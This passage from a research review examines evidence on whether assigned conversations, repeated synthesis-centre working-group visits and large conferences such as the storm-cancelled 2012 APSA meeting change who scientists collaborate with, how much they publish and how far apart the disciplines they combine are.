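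The formula does not favor many short conversations in threes. Suppose nine people have an hour and a half. If they all talk together, each of the 84 possible trios gets 10 scaled minutes. If they split into threes and change partners every half-hour, only nine trios get 10 scaled minutes, and the rest get at most the weaker, separate contact. The better arguments for small groups are the eightfold or tenfold difference in the earlier study and the fact that some people in a group of nine will barely speak.

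Zajdela and Landry say that their analysis does not show causation. They suggest repeating the comparison with alternative schedules for groups of three, but have not done so. Their estimates are probably also less certain than the tiny p-values imply, because each participant belongs to more than a thousand possible trios and an ordinary logistic regression treats those trios as unrelated. Boudreau and colleagues corrected for the same problem among the Harvard pairs.

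### Whether people collaborate, or only with whom

Both the Harvard competition and Scialog required people to apply in teams. At in-person Scialog conferences, 88 percent of participants submit a proposal (RCSA, 2025). When nearly everyone joins a team, the assigned conversations can change who works with whom, but can do little to change how many people collaborate.

Something similar may have happened at Harvard. Of the 224 applications, 148 included only one person from the symposium, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere. Someone who applied with a stranger from their room might otherwise have applied with a regular colleague. Reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as those from other pairs. Boudreau and colleagues take no position on whether such events make science more productive, since the participants could have spent the evening on something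 else.

The 2022 and 2026 analyses also count only who applied together, so they don't show whether those teams went on to publish. At least two-thirds of Scialog proposals win no money, though Feig says that some of the unfunded teams work and publish together anyway.

Changing who works with whom may still be very useful to someone who wants to start a field. If two researchers from different disciplines write a proposal together instead of each writing one with a colleague in their own department, the total amount of collaboration stays the same, but they may produce something that neither department would have. The Harvard results suggest that a single evening rarely leads to this kind of collaboration between people who do not already share a research problem.

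A trial at the University of Florida addresses the displacement question more directly. In *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018) describe how they mapped which researchers had published or held grants together, paired similar research communities and picked one from each pair by lottery. In each chosen community, they offered money to collaborate to two investigators who had not worked together for three years and whose partnership would do most to shorten the chains of collaborators between members. Because the lottery was between whole communities, the trial can show whether a new partnership adds to a community's output or replaces an old one.

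## What repeated working visits do for output and careers

The Harvard scientists met for one evening and Scialog's Fellows meet for three days, but members of a working group at a synthesis centre return several times. If lasting collaboration takes more than one good meeting, repeated visits should produce it. Much of the evidence on this format comes from the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) in Santa Barbara, California, which posts records of who took part and what they published.

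### How a working group runs

Ecologists wanted such a centre because their work keeps them apart. Reichman (2004), in *NCEAS*, points out that much ecological research takes place in isolation at distant field sites, whereas astronomers meet at observatories and physicists at accelerators. According to *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*, the National Science Foundation and the State of California paid for the centre.

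To start a group, one to five leaders submit a proposal with a question that existing data can answer. An advisory board of scientists reviews the proposals. In 2012 NCEAS could fund 6 to 12 new projects, and its board was most interested in those likely to have high-impact results within a year, according to Merkord, in *NCEAS Call for Working Group Proposals*. The leaders invite the other members after winning funding, according to *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science*. The National Evolutionary Synthesis Center (NESCent), a similar centre in North Carolina, also asked applicants to show that their group had never met before (NESCent, *Working Groups*).

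NESCent's groups typically had 10 to 12 members, who met three or four times over two years, for three to five days at a time. A member who attended every meeting therefore spent 9 to 20 days at the centre.

Members spend most of those days working at a table. The Long Term Ecological Research (LTER) Network links American field sites and hosts its own groups at NCEAS. In its guide for group leaders, it warns that cleaning data and making them compatible takes more time than any other part of a project. According to the guide, members eat lunch and dinner together in nearby restaurants, and at least one presents the group's work to the centre's early-career researchers at a Wednesday round table.

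Working groups rarely finish their work in one visit, so members continue at home, sharing code and drafts and meeting online. NCEAS's *Working Group Proposal Planning Guidance* (2024) tells leaders to invite 12 to 16 people to each meeting, including some who will contradict the rest. It also warns that good proposals fail when a group has too few "do-ers", people with the skills and time to work between meetings.

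Online meetings have not replaced the visits. *Maintaining momentum for collaborative working groups in a post-pandemic world* reports that virtual sessions worked for short, well-defined tasks but lost their effectiveness after a few hours, as people tired of the screen or had to deal with local demands. Organisers of such groups wrote the paper and may prefer the format they know, but the finding will be familiar to most people who have spent a day on video calls.

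The visits are cheap for the funder. In one call for proposals, the LTER Network offered up to $55,000 a year, which it considered enough for 12 people to meet three times a year for five days each time. That is about $300 per person per day for travel, lodging and food. That figure excludes the largest cost, the members' time. Their universities pay for that time, or the members give up evenings and other projects.

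### Which groups published most

By 2007, 157 groups had finished their work at NCEAS and produced almost 2,000 publications, or about 13 each, according to *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science*. The ecologist Stephanie Hampton and John Parker, the sociologist who followed the Resilience Alliance, studied what made such groups productive.

In *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis*, Hampton and Parker (2011) combined a large statistical analysis with a decade of research on how members of NCEAS groups interacted. They found that meeting face to face was vital to the groups' success and increased the number of peer-reviewed papers they published.

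Meeting could help in three ways, all consistent with the finding. First, members can clean data and run analyses at home, but they need one another to decide what the results mean and what to do next. Second, a meeting sets a deadline, and members are likely to finish the work they promised shortly before it. Third, according to Collins's theory of interaction rituals, enthusiasm fades and members have to meet again to renew it.

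Two features of a group's membership also helped. Groups that included residents, the postdoctoral and sabbatical fellows based at the centre, published more.

Hampton and Parker found that NCEAS groups produced more when their members came from several institutions. Collaborations spread over many institutions usually produce less, because coordinating them takes effort. The centre may remove most of that work by booking the travel, providing the computing and putting everyone in one room. Or leaders who can recruit from many universities may know more people and choose better ones.

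### Whether productive groups simply meet more often

Groups that met more may have published more because their projects were already going well. A group with a good dataset and two half-written papers has good reason to book another visit, while one that has quarrelled or found its data useless may stop meeting. The same pattern would then appear even if the later meetings contributed nothing.

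Successful groups sometimes meet more often because centres consider past success when funding extra meetings. In 2014 NESCent was able to fund some extra meetings and invited groups that had completed four to apply for a fifth. Applicants had to summarise what they had accomplished and propose a new direction based on it.

Statistical controls can deal with only part of this problem. Hampton and Parker also looked at whether a group included residents and whether its members came from several institutions. Neither variable measures how promising the project was at the start or how well it was going after the first meeting, which is what the objection is about.

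NESCent required applicants to state in their proposals how many meetings they wanted. If leaders at NCEAS planned in the same way and mostly kept to their plans, early success had less opportunity to affect the number of meetings. Reviewers might still have granted more meetings to stronger proposals, though. Some groups probably also met again because they were struggling to finish, which would make meetings look less useful than they are. On balance, the estimated benefit of meetings is more likely to be too high than too low, because members were unpaid and had other things to do, so they would probably stop meeting if their group was failing.

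NESCent could have settled much of this by choosing eligible groups by lottery and comparing what the winners and losers published afterwards. The pandemic also stopped visits for reasons unrelated to any group's progress, but it is a worse natural experiment because it disrupted the members' other work.

In its call for 2026–27 groups, *Cedar Creek Ecological Synthesis Working Groups*, Cedar Creek Ecosystem Science Reserve encourages applicants to read the 2011 study for best practices. It offers each group two meetings, fewer than NESCent's groups usually had.

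### What residents add

Residents stay on when visiting members go home after a week. One way they could help a group is by spreading ideas. A resident who joins several groups can tell one of them about a method that another used last month. *Science Incubators*, an account of synthesis centres that draws on NESCent, describes a changing community of fellows, visitors and students whose contact with many projects breaks down barriers between disciplines.

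Residents also help by doing more of the work. A resident lives near the centre's computing staff, has a job devoted to synthesis and can keep cleaning data after everyone else has returned to teaching. NCEAS warns leaders that postdocs can help with this work but cannot do all of it. NESCent attached graduate students to groups for a semester and expected them to lead parts of the research and write them up.

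A funder needs to know whether residents help mainly by working or by carrying ideas between groups, because only the second requires them to live where the groups meet. If the work matters more, a group could hire an analyst anywhere and get the same benefit. The association that Hampton and Parker found fits both explanations, as well as a third, that residents join the groups that already look most exciting.

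### Co-authors increase more reliably than papers

Taking part in a group also seems to affect members' careers. Hampton and Parker found that participants had more co-authors and more visible work after their first group. But the study only compared participants before and after, and leaders had chosen them, so part of the change may reflect the normal growth of a good career. The centre also supported both authors, so evidence from other places would help.

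The first of three later studies concerns the National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS) in Tennessee, which brought mathematicians and biologists together in groups much like those at NCEAS. *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014) found that taking part had a significant positive effect on collaboration and a moderate one on publishing in new fields. The lead author, who worked at the centre, gave the sizes of these effects in an earlier talk, *Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities* (Bishop, 2013).

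The other two studies look at larger and longer commitments than a few visits. Garner, Porter and colleagues (2018) evaluated iUTAH, a statewide project on Utah's water, in *Measuring and Visualizing Research Collaboration and Productivity*. In *Membership in team science institute enhances diversity of researchers' collaboration networks*, Barley, Dinh and colleagues (2025) studied an American campus institute for biology, which they call the Nature Institute to protect its members' privacy. The institute gives researchers seed money, shared laboratories and technical help while they keep their posts in their home departments.

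| Study | People compared | Co-authors | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 46 faculty from six groups, before and after | 40% more | No detectable effect |
| Garner and colleagues | 45 project members and two comparison sets of 45 | Marked increase | Increase relative to the comparison sets |
| Barley and colleagues | 208 people who joined and 60 matched researchers who never did | 22% more than the matched researchers' growth would predict | No significant difference |

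The NIMBioS figures come from regressions that control for gender, tenure, social-science background, year of doctorate and earlier output. The participants all joined in 2009, and Bishop compared their publications from 2007–08 with those from 2010–11. Collaboration across institutions rose by 45 percent, and the number of countries their co-authors came from rose by 21 percent. But the study had no comparison group, and the number of articles barely changed, from 276 to 272.

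The 40 percent rise in co-authors does not necessarily mean that members changed their working habits, because a single paper from each group could account for much of it. The six groups had between 12 and 21 members. If everyone in a group of 12 signs one paper, each of them can gain eleven co-authors without ever writing with those people again.

Bishop also interviewed six participants, chosen mainly because their publishing had changed a great deal. They credited organised leaders, a welcoming atmosphere and a habit of splitting into subgroups, and they said they had worked with people from other fields whom they would not otherwise have met. In the least successful case, the interviewee blamed poor organisation, the wrong people and leaders who didn't follow through. These accounts are plausible, but six interviews can't show how often well-organised groups fail.

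The iUTAH study has a stronger design because it compares members with both people in other Utah environmental research centres and environmental researchers who belonged to no centre. The first comparison helps show whether iUTAH did more than centres usually do. Garner and colleagues compared publications from 2010–12 with those from 2014–16 and found that co-authoring rose among junior and senior faculty, among men and women, and across organisations and disciplines. Members' paper counts and citation rates also rose relative to those of the comparison researchers, although people in other centres remained the most cited.

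Garner and colleagues call their findings suggestive because the controls are imperfect. The project also had a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation, according to iUTAH EPSCoR. A grant of that size pays for people and equipment as well as meetings, so it could have raised the number of papers even if the members had never become friendly.

Barley and colleagues have the most informative numbers. They counted each researcher's papers and co-authors in the four years before and the four years after joining, leaving out the year of joining itself. The average member went from 15.6 papers to 23.7 and from 35.5 co-authors to 62.1. (The paper calls these increases of 151 and 175 percent, but those are the later figures as percentages of the earlier ones. The actual increases are 52 and 75 percent.)

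Most of that growth would have happened anyway. The matched researchers came from the same departments and had joined them at about the same time, and their number of co-authors grew by a factor of about 1.44 over the same years. At that rate, the average member would have gone from 35.5 co-authors to about 51. Members ended up with 1.22 times that number, or about 62, so membership seems to have added about 11 co-authors over four years. The 95 percent interval for the 1.22 is 1.09 to 1.36, which corresponds to about 5 to 18 extra co-authors. Longer author lists don't explain the difference, because the average list grew by less than one name per paper for both members and non-members.

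This calculation is a difference-in-differences in multiplicative form, so it also assumes parallel trends, which is hard to defend here. Barley and colleagues matched people on department and career stage but not on how much they collaborated, and those who joined already had about four times as many co-authors as those who didn't. Because the groups started so far apart, the estimate roughly doubles if one expects them to grow by the same number rather than the same percentage. The institute also admitted only people committed to an interdisciplinary agenda, so some may have joined because they were about to start such work. Barley and colleagues say they can't tell whether the institute generated new collaborations or amplified an inclination that members already had.

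The difference in papers was not significant, but membership may still have reduced the number of papers. The interval runs from 0.61 to 1.33, which is consistent with anything from 39% fewer papers to 33% more.

Still, the number of co-authors increased in every study, while papers clearly increased only in iUTAH, which had the large grant. This is compatible with the finding that meeting in person helps a group publish, because a member who writes three papers with the group may write three fewer with other people. As at Harvard and Scialog, the format may affect whom researchers work with more than how much they do. That could be enough to start a field, provided the new partners keep working together.

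### What happens after the money runs out

None of these studies follows the same collaborators past the end of their funding to see whether they still work together. At NIMBioS, the "after" period began in January 2010, before the six groups held their last meetings between November 2010 and September 2011. The years 2014–16 fell in the middle of iUTAH, which ran from 2012 to 2018. Members of the campus institute could still use its laboratories and staff throughout the four years that Barley and colleagues counted. Hampton and Parker found that people had more co-authors after joining a group, but many of those co-authors could have written one paper with them and then lost touch.

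The same gap exists outside ecology. *Building bridges, breaking silos* reports that ties across disciplines in an American centre for addiction research grew from 21 to 180 over three surveys between 2020 and 2025. The paper notes that evaluators seldom examine how such ties form and grow, but it too counted ties inside a centre that was supporting them.

A longer follow-up would also have to account for slow publication, because a paper that appears two years after the last meeting may report work the group finished at that meeting. Joint papers on a new topic, begun after the centre stopped paying, would be much better evidence of continued collaboration. Grant applications would help too, because people who apply together intend to keep working together. NIMBioS lists 21 grant proposals from its working groups, compared with more than 300 journal papers, but doesn't say how many of the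 proposals were funded.

The LTER Network's *Stories about Synthesis Science* says that funding ends after two years but that many groups go on producing research. One example began in the early 2010s, when four graduate students noticed that experimental plots in a Kansas prairie, less than 10 metres apart and meant to be identical, had developed completely different plant communities. According to the LTER Network, the working group that grew out of this observation is still developing new ways to study such changes around the world. Organisers are unlikely to write about groups that stopped working together, however, so these stories can't show how common it is for groups to continue.

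The closest thing to a count is the survey in *Working groups, gender, and publication impact of Canada's ecology and evolution faculty*, where most participants said their latest group had led to collaborations that they carried into new projects. About a quarter had reused a database the group built, and about a quarter said the group had led to funding opportunities. The faster growth in H-index also persisted for at least ten years after a researcher's first working-group paper, though continued citations of old papers could explain this without any further collaboration.

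Only a small minority of researchers completed the survey, and their answers don't distinguish collaborations that continued independently from those that another centre supported. Of the respondents who had been in a working group, 85 percent had been in more than one, and many centres report informally that they see the same people repeatedly. Some of the new projects may therefore have been further working groups funded by another centre.

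## How far apart the disciplines joined at these centres are

Working groups give their members new co-authors, but an ecologist who starts writing with a fisheries biologist has crossed a much smaller gap than one who starts writing with an economist. This matters to anyone who hopes to found a field between disciplines that have had little contact. At Harvard, one evening of conversation produced extra partnerships mainly between people in the same clinical area. The evidence on repeated visits, most of it from ecology, suggests that they usually don't produce partnerships between more distant disciplines either, even though members have time to learn one another's vocabulary.

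### Variety, evenness and disparity

A paper can be diverse in three ways. Variety is the number of topics or disciplines it joins. Evenness, also called balance, is how equal their shares of the paper are. Disparity is how unlike one another they are. A paper on birds, bats and insects has more variety than a paper on birds and tax law, but much less disparity.

Variety is a simple count, n. For evenness, let pᵢ be the share of the paper devoted to topic i. Then

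Shannon evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln n

The numerator is Shannon entropy, which rises when a paper covers more topics and when it covers them more evenly. Dividing by ln n, the maximum entropy for n topics, makes the score measure only evenness. A paper split equally between two topics scores 1, and a paper split 90 to 10 scores 0.47.

Disparity requires a distance dᵢⱼ between every two topics. Analysts usually take one minus the cosine similarity, which puts the distance near 0 for topics that keep turning up together in the literature and near 1 for topics that almost never do. The plain average of these distances measures disparity alone. Rao-Stirling diversity, named after the statistician C. R. Rao and the policy researcher Andy Stirling, combines all three properties by weighting each distance by the shares of both topics:

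Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. The result is the average distance between two passages picked at random from the paper, where two passages on the same topic are at distance 0.

A paper that joins two equal topics at a distance of 0.8 scores 0.40, because each order of the pair contributes 0.8 × ½ × ½ = 0.2. A paper that joins three equal topics, each 0.4 from the others, scores 0.27, because each of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.4 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.044. The second paper is less diverse despite having more topics. Adding more topics at the same distance would still leave its score below 0.40, because n equal topics at distance d score d × (1 − 1/n), which is always less than d.

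### More topics, but slightly closer ones

In *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* (2021), Edward Hackett, John Parker, Stephanie Hampton and nine colleagues applied these measures to NCEAS and NESCent, the two longest-running synthesis centres. They compared 1,526 papers that the centres had produced by 2013 with 396,852 papers from elsewhere. The latter came from leading journals in ecology, evolution, conservation, fisheries and forestry, general journals such as *Nature*, and other journals in which the centres' groups often published.

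Hackett and colleagues identified topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that groups words by how often they occur in the same documents. They ran it on titles, abstracts and keywords, and 152 of the 200 resulting topics were substantive. They wanted to measure what a paper is about, rather than classify the journals it cites as most earlier studies had, because synthesis should change the content of the work and not just its bibliography.

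| Measure | Centre papers | Other papers | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety (number of topics) | 6.75 | 6.18 | +0.20 |
| Shannon evenness | 0.855 | 0.812 | +0.014 |
| Disparity (average distance) | 0.417 | 0.461 | −0.009 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.33 | 0.34 | +0.006 |

The adjusted differences control for each paper's year, main topic, and numbers of authors, institutions and references, along with some technical features of the text.

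Centre papers joined slightly more topics and balanced them better, but the topics were more alike. These differences roughly cancel out in the Rao-Stirling score, as they could in the worked example. Hackett and colleagues had expected centre papers to be more diverse on every measure. NCEAS had supported two of them, Hampton and Parker, so a result that disappointed the group is easier to believe.

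The adjustment removes about four-fifths of the gap in disparity, probably because centre groups choose subjects whose neighbouring topics lie close together. The unadjusted gap is more useful to a funder who wants to know how far apart the topics at a centre are, since choosing subjects is part of what a centre does. The adjusted gap, which is almost zero, comes closer to measuring what the centre adds once a group has its subject. By either measure, the centres did not join more distant topics than other researchers in and around ecology did.

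Papers with more authors were less diverse on almost every measure, perhaps because people often collaborate to get similar work done faster, so the members of a large team may have the same skills. Papers with more institutions were more diverse. The adjusted difference in variety is about as large as that associated with six extra institutions.

Centre papers were nevertheless cited far more often, averaging 82.7 citations by 2013, against 42.9 for the others. Of the centre papers, 12.7 percent were among the most-cited 5 percent, against 5.9 percent of the others. They still drew about 67 percent more citations after controlling for team size, journal, topic and diversity. Hackett and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to an unmeasured quality of the centres, perhaps the trust and energy that build up when people work together in seclusion. A simpler explanation is that many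 of the papers may be syntheses, as in the Canadian data, and the regressions do not adjust for the type of paper.

Diversity cannot explain the centres' advantage, because greater diversity on all seven of the study's measures was associated with fewer citations. The coefficients imply a modest relationship, although the paper calls it strong. An extra topic was associated with about 2.5 percent fewer citations, and a rise of 0.1 in Rao-Stirling diversity with about 4 percent fewer.

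### Why more diverse papers might be cited less

Combinations of distant disciplines may fail more often. *Overcoming disciplinary divides in scientific collaboration*, a review of research on science teams, lists several causes. Members use different jargon and methods and disagree about what counts as knowledge, and the discipline with the largest grants may decide the project's direction. *The conservative turn in science* (2026) describes a theory of optimal cognitive distance, in which combinations that are too close add little new, while those that are too distant exceed what either side can absorb. The same paper finds that citations between disciplines have shifted from work with no shared ground towards work that partly overlaps. The centres' preference for near topics may therefore be part of a general trend in science.

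*Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este, 2015) tested the three kinds of diversity separately on 62,408 papers from cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and physics. It measured diversity by the subject categories of the journals each paper cited, and counted citations over five years. Papers that drew on more categories were cited more, while papers with greater balance or disparity were cited less. Rao-Stirling diversity showed no relationship with citations, because it combines properties that are related to them in opposite directions.

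They also report that citations first rise with disparity and then fall. Their equation puts the peak at a disparity of about 0.29, roughly two standard deviations below the average paper's score of 0.58. For nearly all papers, then, greater disparity went with fewer citations, so the result seems to give little support for an optimal distance between disciplines.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues give two possible explanations for why papers that combine distant disciplines are cited less, and do not choose between them. Such combinations may be riskier and produce worse research, or readers may be reluctant to cite papers that mix unfamiliar bodies of knowledge. Citation counts alone cannot distinguish poor research from good research that readers lack the training to appreciate.

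The penalty may also depend on when citations are counted. *Interdisciplinarity and Impact* (Wang, Thijs and Glänzel, 2015) followed 646,669 papers from 2001 and found that, within the same journal, those with greater disparity received fewer citations in their first three years but more over thirteen. A five-year count may therefore stop too early. The average paper in Hackett's study appeared in about 2006 and had about seven years to collect citations, so delay could account for some of the penalty. The same delay would mislead a funder who decides after three years whether to continue a retreat, because the most distant collaborations would look worst at that point.

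Over the longer period, Wang and colleagues found that papers split evenly between disciplines were cited less than papers with one core discipline and some borrowing from others. They warn against concluding that a group should have a home discipline and a few outsiders. The lower citation counts may mean that even splits produce worse research, or that a science organised by discipline undervalues them.

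A 2013 study by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, which both 2015 papers discuss, points in a similar direction. It found that papers were most likely to become highly cited if they combined references in mostly conventional ways, with a few very unusual combinations. Hackett and colleagues wonder whether centres strike a similar balance. Their own data give this little support, because even the most distant topic pairs were slightly closer in centre papers than in other papers (a distance of 0.82 against 0.84).

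Some studies find that interdisciplinary work is cited more. *Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examined research on reusing materials and reducing waste, leaving out review articles because they attract so many citations. Papers by teams from several disciplines were cited more than papers by teams from one, regardless of the number of authors. This conflicts with Hackett's result less than it seems to, because the circular-economy study classified the authors, while Hackett and colleagues classified the text, and an economist and a chemist can write a paper together on one narrow topic.

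The measures record how scattered a paper's sources are, so they may also miss what matters most, which is whether anyone combined those sources well. *Embedding or bridging?* (2026) uses a newer method, in which a language model represents each cited article as a list of numbers and the score is the 90th percentile of the distances between these lists, but it cautions that a high score still indicates dispersion and not successful integration. The same can be true of whole organisations. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) found that Imperial College London's business school was the most diverse of those it studied, partly because it housed researchers on healthcare management. However, having health and management research in one school did not appear to lead to any exchange between them.

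A text-based measure may also underrate groups that integrate their disciplines well. Such a group may develop a common vocabulary and write an abstract in which the original disciplines are hard to tell apart. The model would then find a few neighbouring topics and score the paper lower than one that reported each discipline's findings in separate sentences. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their measure against other properties of the articles. They could do so by asking experts to read a sample of the papers.

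### The Keck Futures Initiative

The National Academies' Keck Futures Initiative set out to join more distant fields than an ecological centre does. It began in 2003 with $40 million from the W. M. Keck Foundation. It held three-day conferences for scientists, engineers and medical researchers, and later artists, and then gave seed grants to some participants. According to the National Academies' *Collaborations of Consequence* (2018), 202 grants worth $14.6 million led to 205 publications. That is about one paper per grant, compared with about 13 per group at NCEAS, though an NCEAS group had more members and met several times.

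The programme's evaluators developed an Integration score, from 0 to 1, to test whether the programme produced integrated work. Like Rao-Stirling diversity, the score rises when a paper cites journals in subject categories that are far apart. Porter, Cohen and colleagues, who worked on the metrics, were programme staff and consultants, so they had some interest in a flattering result.

The evaluators applied the integration score to research from a conference on smart prosthetics. This should have been a favourable case, since an artificial limb needs neuroscience, materials and robotics. They found 14 journal articles, which came from seven of the 14 funded projects and had a mean score of 0.69. In an earlier benchmark, random samples of 100 papers averaged 0.60 in neuroscience and 0.69 in biomedical engineering. The National Academies concede that the integration in the prosthetics papers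 "may not be exceptional".

The benchmark was hard to beat because ordinary research already scored high. *How interdisciplinary is a given body of research?* (2008) reports what it calls a surprisingly high level of interdisciplinarity in samples from 22 subject categories. Biomedical engineers routinely cite both biology and engineering without needing a special conference to prompt them. This suggests that the score is a better measure of a paper's subject than of whether a meeting changed the paper.

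Among the 14 papers, those with higher Integration scores were cited more (a correlation of 0.40), which seems to contradict Hackett's result. But the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.77, and the evaluators did not adjust for the papers' ages, so this evidence is too weak to outweigh a result based on several hundred thousand papers.

The comparison with expert reviewers is more informative, as they ranked two projects in the opposite order from the scores. Reviewers judged a project on giving prosthetic limbs a sense of position to be well integrated, and its three papers scored 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62, close to the average. They did not consider Gerald Loeb's project on touch sensors especially integrative, but its two papers scored 0.74 and 0.84. Two projects are too few to show how often the scores and the experts disagree.

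One of Loeb's papers drew heavily on neuroscience but appeared in a robotics journal. By 2011, other papers had cited it 24 times, with many of the citations in engineering journals, four in robotics journals and none in neuroscience journals. Anyone who looked only at its reception in neuroscience would have called it a failure.

By August 2018, a wider search had found 179 papers that acknowledged the programme, in journals from 89 of the database's 251 subject categories. Each conference had a different theme, so the programme as a whole would show this breadth even if every paper were narrow. After five years, a review panel had asked the programme to broaden its intellectual span. According to the National Academies' *Five- and Ten-Year Review Summaries and Panel Members*, the organisers responded with themes closer to the social and behavioural sciences, such as collective behaviour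 "from cells to societies". The prosthetics grants date from 2007, so the only papers with published scores probably come from the programme's narrower years. No one has measured whether the later conferences joined more distant fields.

### Diversity inside 22 working groups

Both evaluations looked at finished papers. Specht and Crowston also recorded who was in each group, so they could ask whether inviting people from more disciplines leads to work that draws on more disciplines. Their 22 groups came from two synthesis centres and DataONE, an American project on sharing environmental data. The groups had 389 members from 28 countries and had published 157 papers by August 2020.

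They measured the mix of disciplines in each group by Shannon entropy, calculated from each discipline's share of the members. They applied the same formula to the fields of the journals that a group cited and published in. Groups with more disciplines cited a wider range of fields and published in a wider range of journals. The share of women in a group predicted the range of its citations more strongly than its mix of disciplines did. Groups with members from more countries published in a narrower range of journals.

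Entropy does not measure how far apart disciplines are, however, so an ecologist and a freshwater biologist count as no less diverse than an ecologist and a lawyer. Ecologists made up 23 percent of the members, and people in computing, data science, statistics and modelling made up a similar share. The groups were diverse mostly because ecologists worked with people who could handle their data. That is useful, but it does not show that more distant disciplines would do as well.

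Groups that cited and published more widely also produced more papers. The link with publishing widely exists partly because a group with more papers can spread them over more fields. The group with the narrowest range of journals had two papers, one in biology and one in environmental science, and scored 0.693. That is ln 2, the highest score two papers can reach if each belongs to one field. A group with 18 papers could have scored up to 2.89, and the group with the widest range scored 1.87. The number of papers has less effect on the link with citing widely, since even a single paper usually cites dozens of articles.

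Citations per paper were highest for groups in the middle of the range, an inverted U that again fits the theory of optimal distance. But Specht and Crowston fitted an equation with eight coefficients to only 22 groups, so a few unusual groups could have produced the curve. The sample probably also understates the risks of diversity, because groups without publications tended not to answer the survey and the study left out any group in which fewer than 20 percent of members responded.

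The members' comments add detail that the scores leave out. One group split into people who could process the data and people who could not. Those who could not process it developed the concepts instead, and one of the data processors regretted having had no part in that. The team was mixed, but people with different skills did separate jobs. In another group, researchers and officials from a management agency had trouble understanding each other's terms, so they wrote a paper largely about terminology. This was closer to integration, and a single retreat might not have allowed enough time for it.

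Members of groups that cited more widely were less satisfied and thought their groups less effective, even though those groups published more. Only 92 people answered these questions, so the result is tentative. Members may have felt this way because reading outside one's discipline is slow and can make an expert feel like a beginner. Those who find the work unpleasant may stop coming before the group's members understand one another.

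## Large conferences compared with small secluded meetings

Working groups mostly join neighbouring topics, so a researcher who wants a partner in a more distant field might do better at a large conference with thousands of people. But Neil Gordon, the chemistry educator who started the best-known series of small meetings, thought large gatherings spent too much time on formal talks about established results, according to *Functional informality*, Kotsou's (2023) history of Gordon's conferences.

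Still, people do find collaborators at conferences. Zajdela and Landry cite a 2015 survey in which one in six collaborators who worked in different places had met at one. Some of them would have found each other anyway, so we can't tell from the survey how many partnerships depended on the conference. Knowing what happens when a conference doesn't take place helps answer that question.

### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac stopped

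The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans as Hurricane Isaac approached, less than 48 hours before the meeting was due to open on 30 August. It had already published the programme, so anyone could look up who would have been there. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses the cancellation to estimate how many collaborations a large conference produces.

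Campos and colleagues needed a similar conference that had gone ahead. The Midwest Political Science Association holds a four-day meeting in almost the same format every April, so its 2012 meeting was over before the hurricane. They collected the programmes of both meetings from 2009 to 2012, which named 17,467 academics and gave about 86 million possible pairs. They checked who went on to write a working paper or article with someone on the same programme. They ignored working papers from the first year after a meeting and articles from roughly the first two and a half years, because the authors had probably done most of that work before the meeting. They also left out pairs who were already presenting a paper together.

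The estimate is a difference-in-differences, meaning the change at APSA in 2012 minus the change at the Midwest meeting. Across all eight meetings, 15.6 percent of participants later wrote something with another participant. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 4.1 points, so the effect could be quite small. In a simpler version of the calculation, the storm prevented 76 partnerships out of almost nine million possible pairs.

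Anything else unusual about APSA in 2012 could distort this result, so Campos and colleagues checked the most likely sources of distortion. More than a thousand academics had signed a petition to boycott the meeting because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages, but the signatories did not become more likely to attend the Midwest meeting instead. The storm also stopped the job interviews that take place alongside the conference, but the proportion of candidates who found academic posts that year was the same as in the years before and after. These checks are reassuring, but there was only one storm, and the interval reflects variation between academics rather than between cancelled conferences, so the true uncertainty is larger.

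### Who lost collaborators

The loss was mainly in partnerships between universities. The share of participants who later wrote with someone from another university fell by about 2.2 percentage points, from an average of 12 percent, while the change within universities was small and not significant. This makes sense, because colleagues in the same department can meet without travelling to a conference.

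Participants with closely related interests also seem to have lost more. APSA sorts most of its papers into 52 themes, and the chance of collaborating with someone in the same theme fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 4.9 percent, so a conference that goes ahead roughly doubles the chance. The drop for people in different themes was about half as large and not statistically significant. Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences mainly help people who already work on similar topics in different places.

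The finding about similar topics is less certain than the finding about different places. Many people on the programme were co-authors of a paper that someone else may have presented, so they might never have planned to attend. When Campos and colleagues limited the sample to the 69 percent who were almost certainly going, the loss within themes halved and was no longer significant, while the loss between themes grew. The loss between universities held up in both samples.

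Being in the same session made no detectable difference, but sharing a room at Harvard did. Perhaps this is because people at a political science panel mostly listen to four papers instead of talking to one another.

Campos and colleagues also asked whether conferences open up closed circles of co-authors. They used the clustering coefficient, which is the share of a person's co-authors who have also written with one another:

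clustering = pairs of co-authors who have written together ÷ all pairs of co-authors

A person's four co-authors form six pairs. If two of those pairs have written together, the person's clustering coefficient is 0.33. It falls when the person starts writing with people who haven't written with any of the existing co-authors.

In the years after each meeting, APSA participants' coefficients fell by 0.047 for the 2009 meeting, 0.040 for 2010, 0.039 for 2011 and 0.030 for 2012. The 2012 meeting was cancelled, so the circles of people who missed out on a meeting opened up least. The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The falls had been getting smaller every year, so part of the 2012 figure may just continue that trend. With the Midwest meeting as a control, the effect was significant only after Campos and colleagues excluded people who had attended both conferences in the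 same year.

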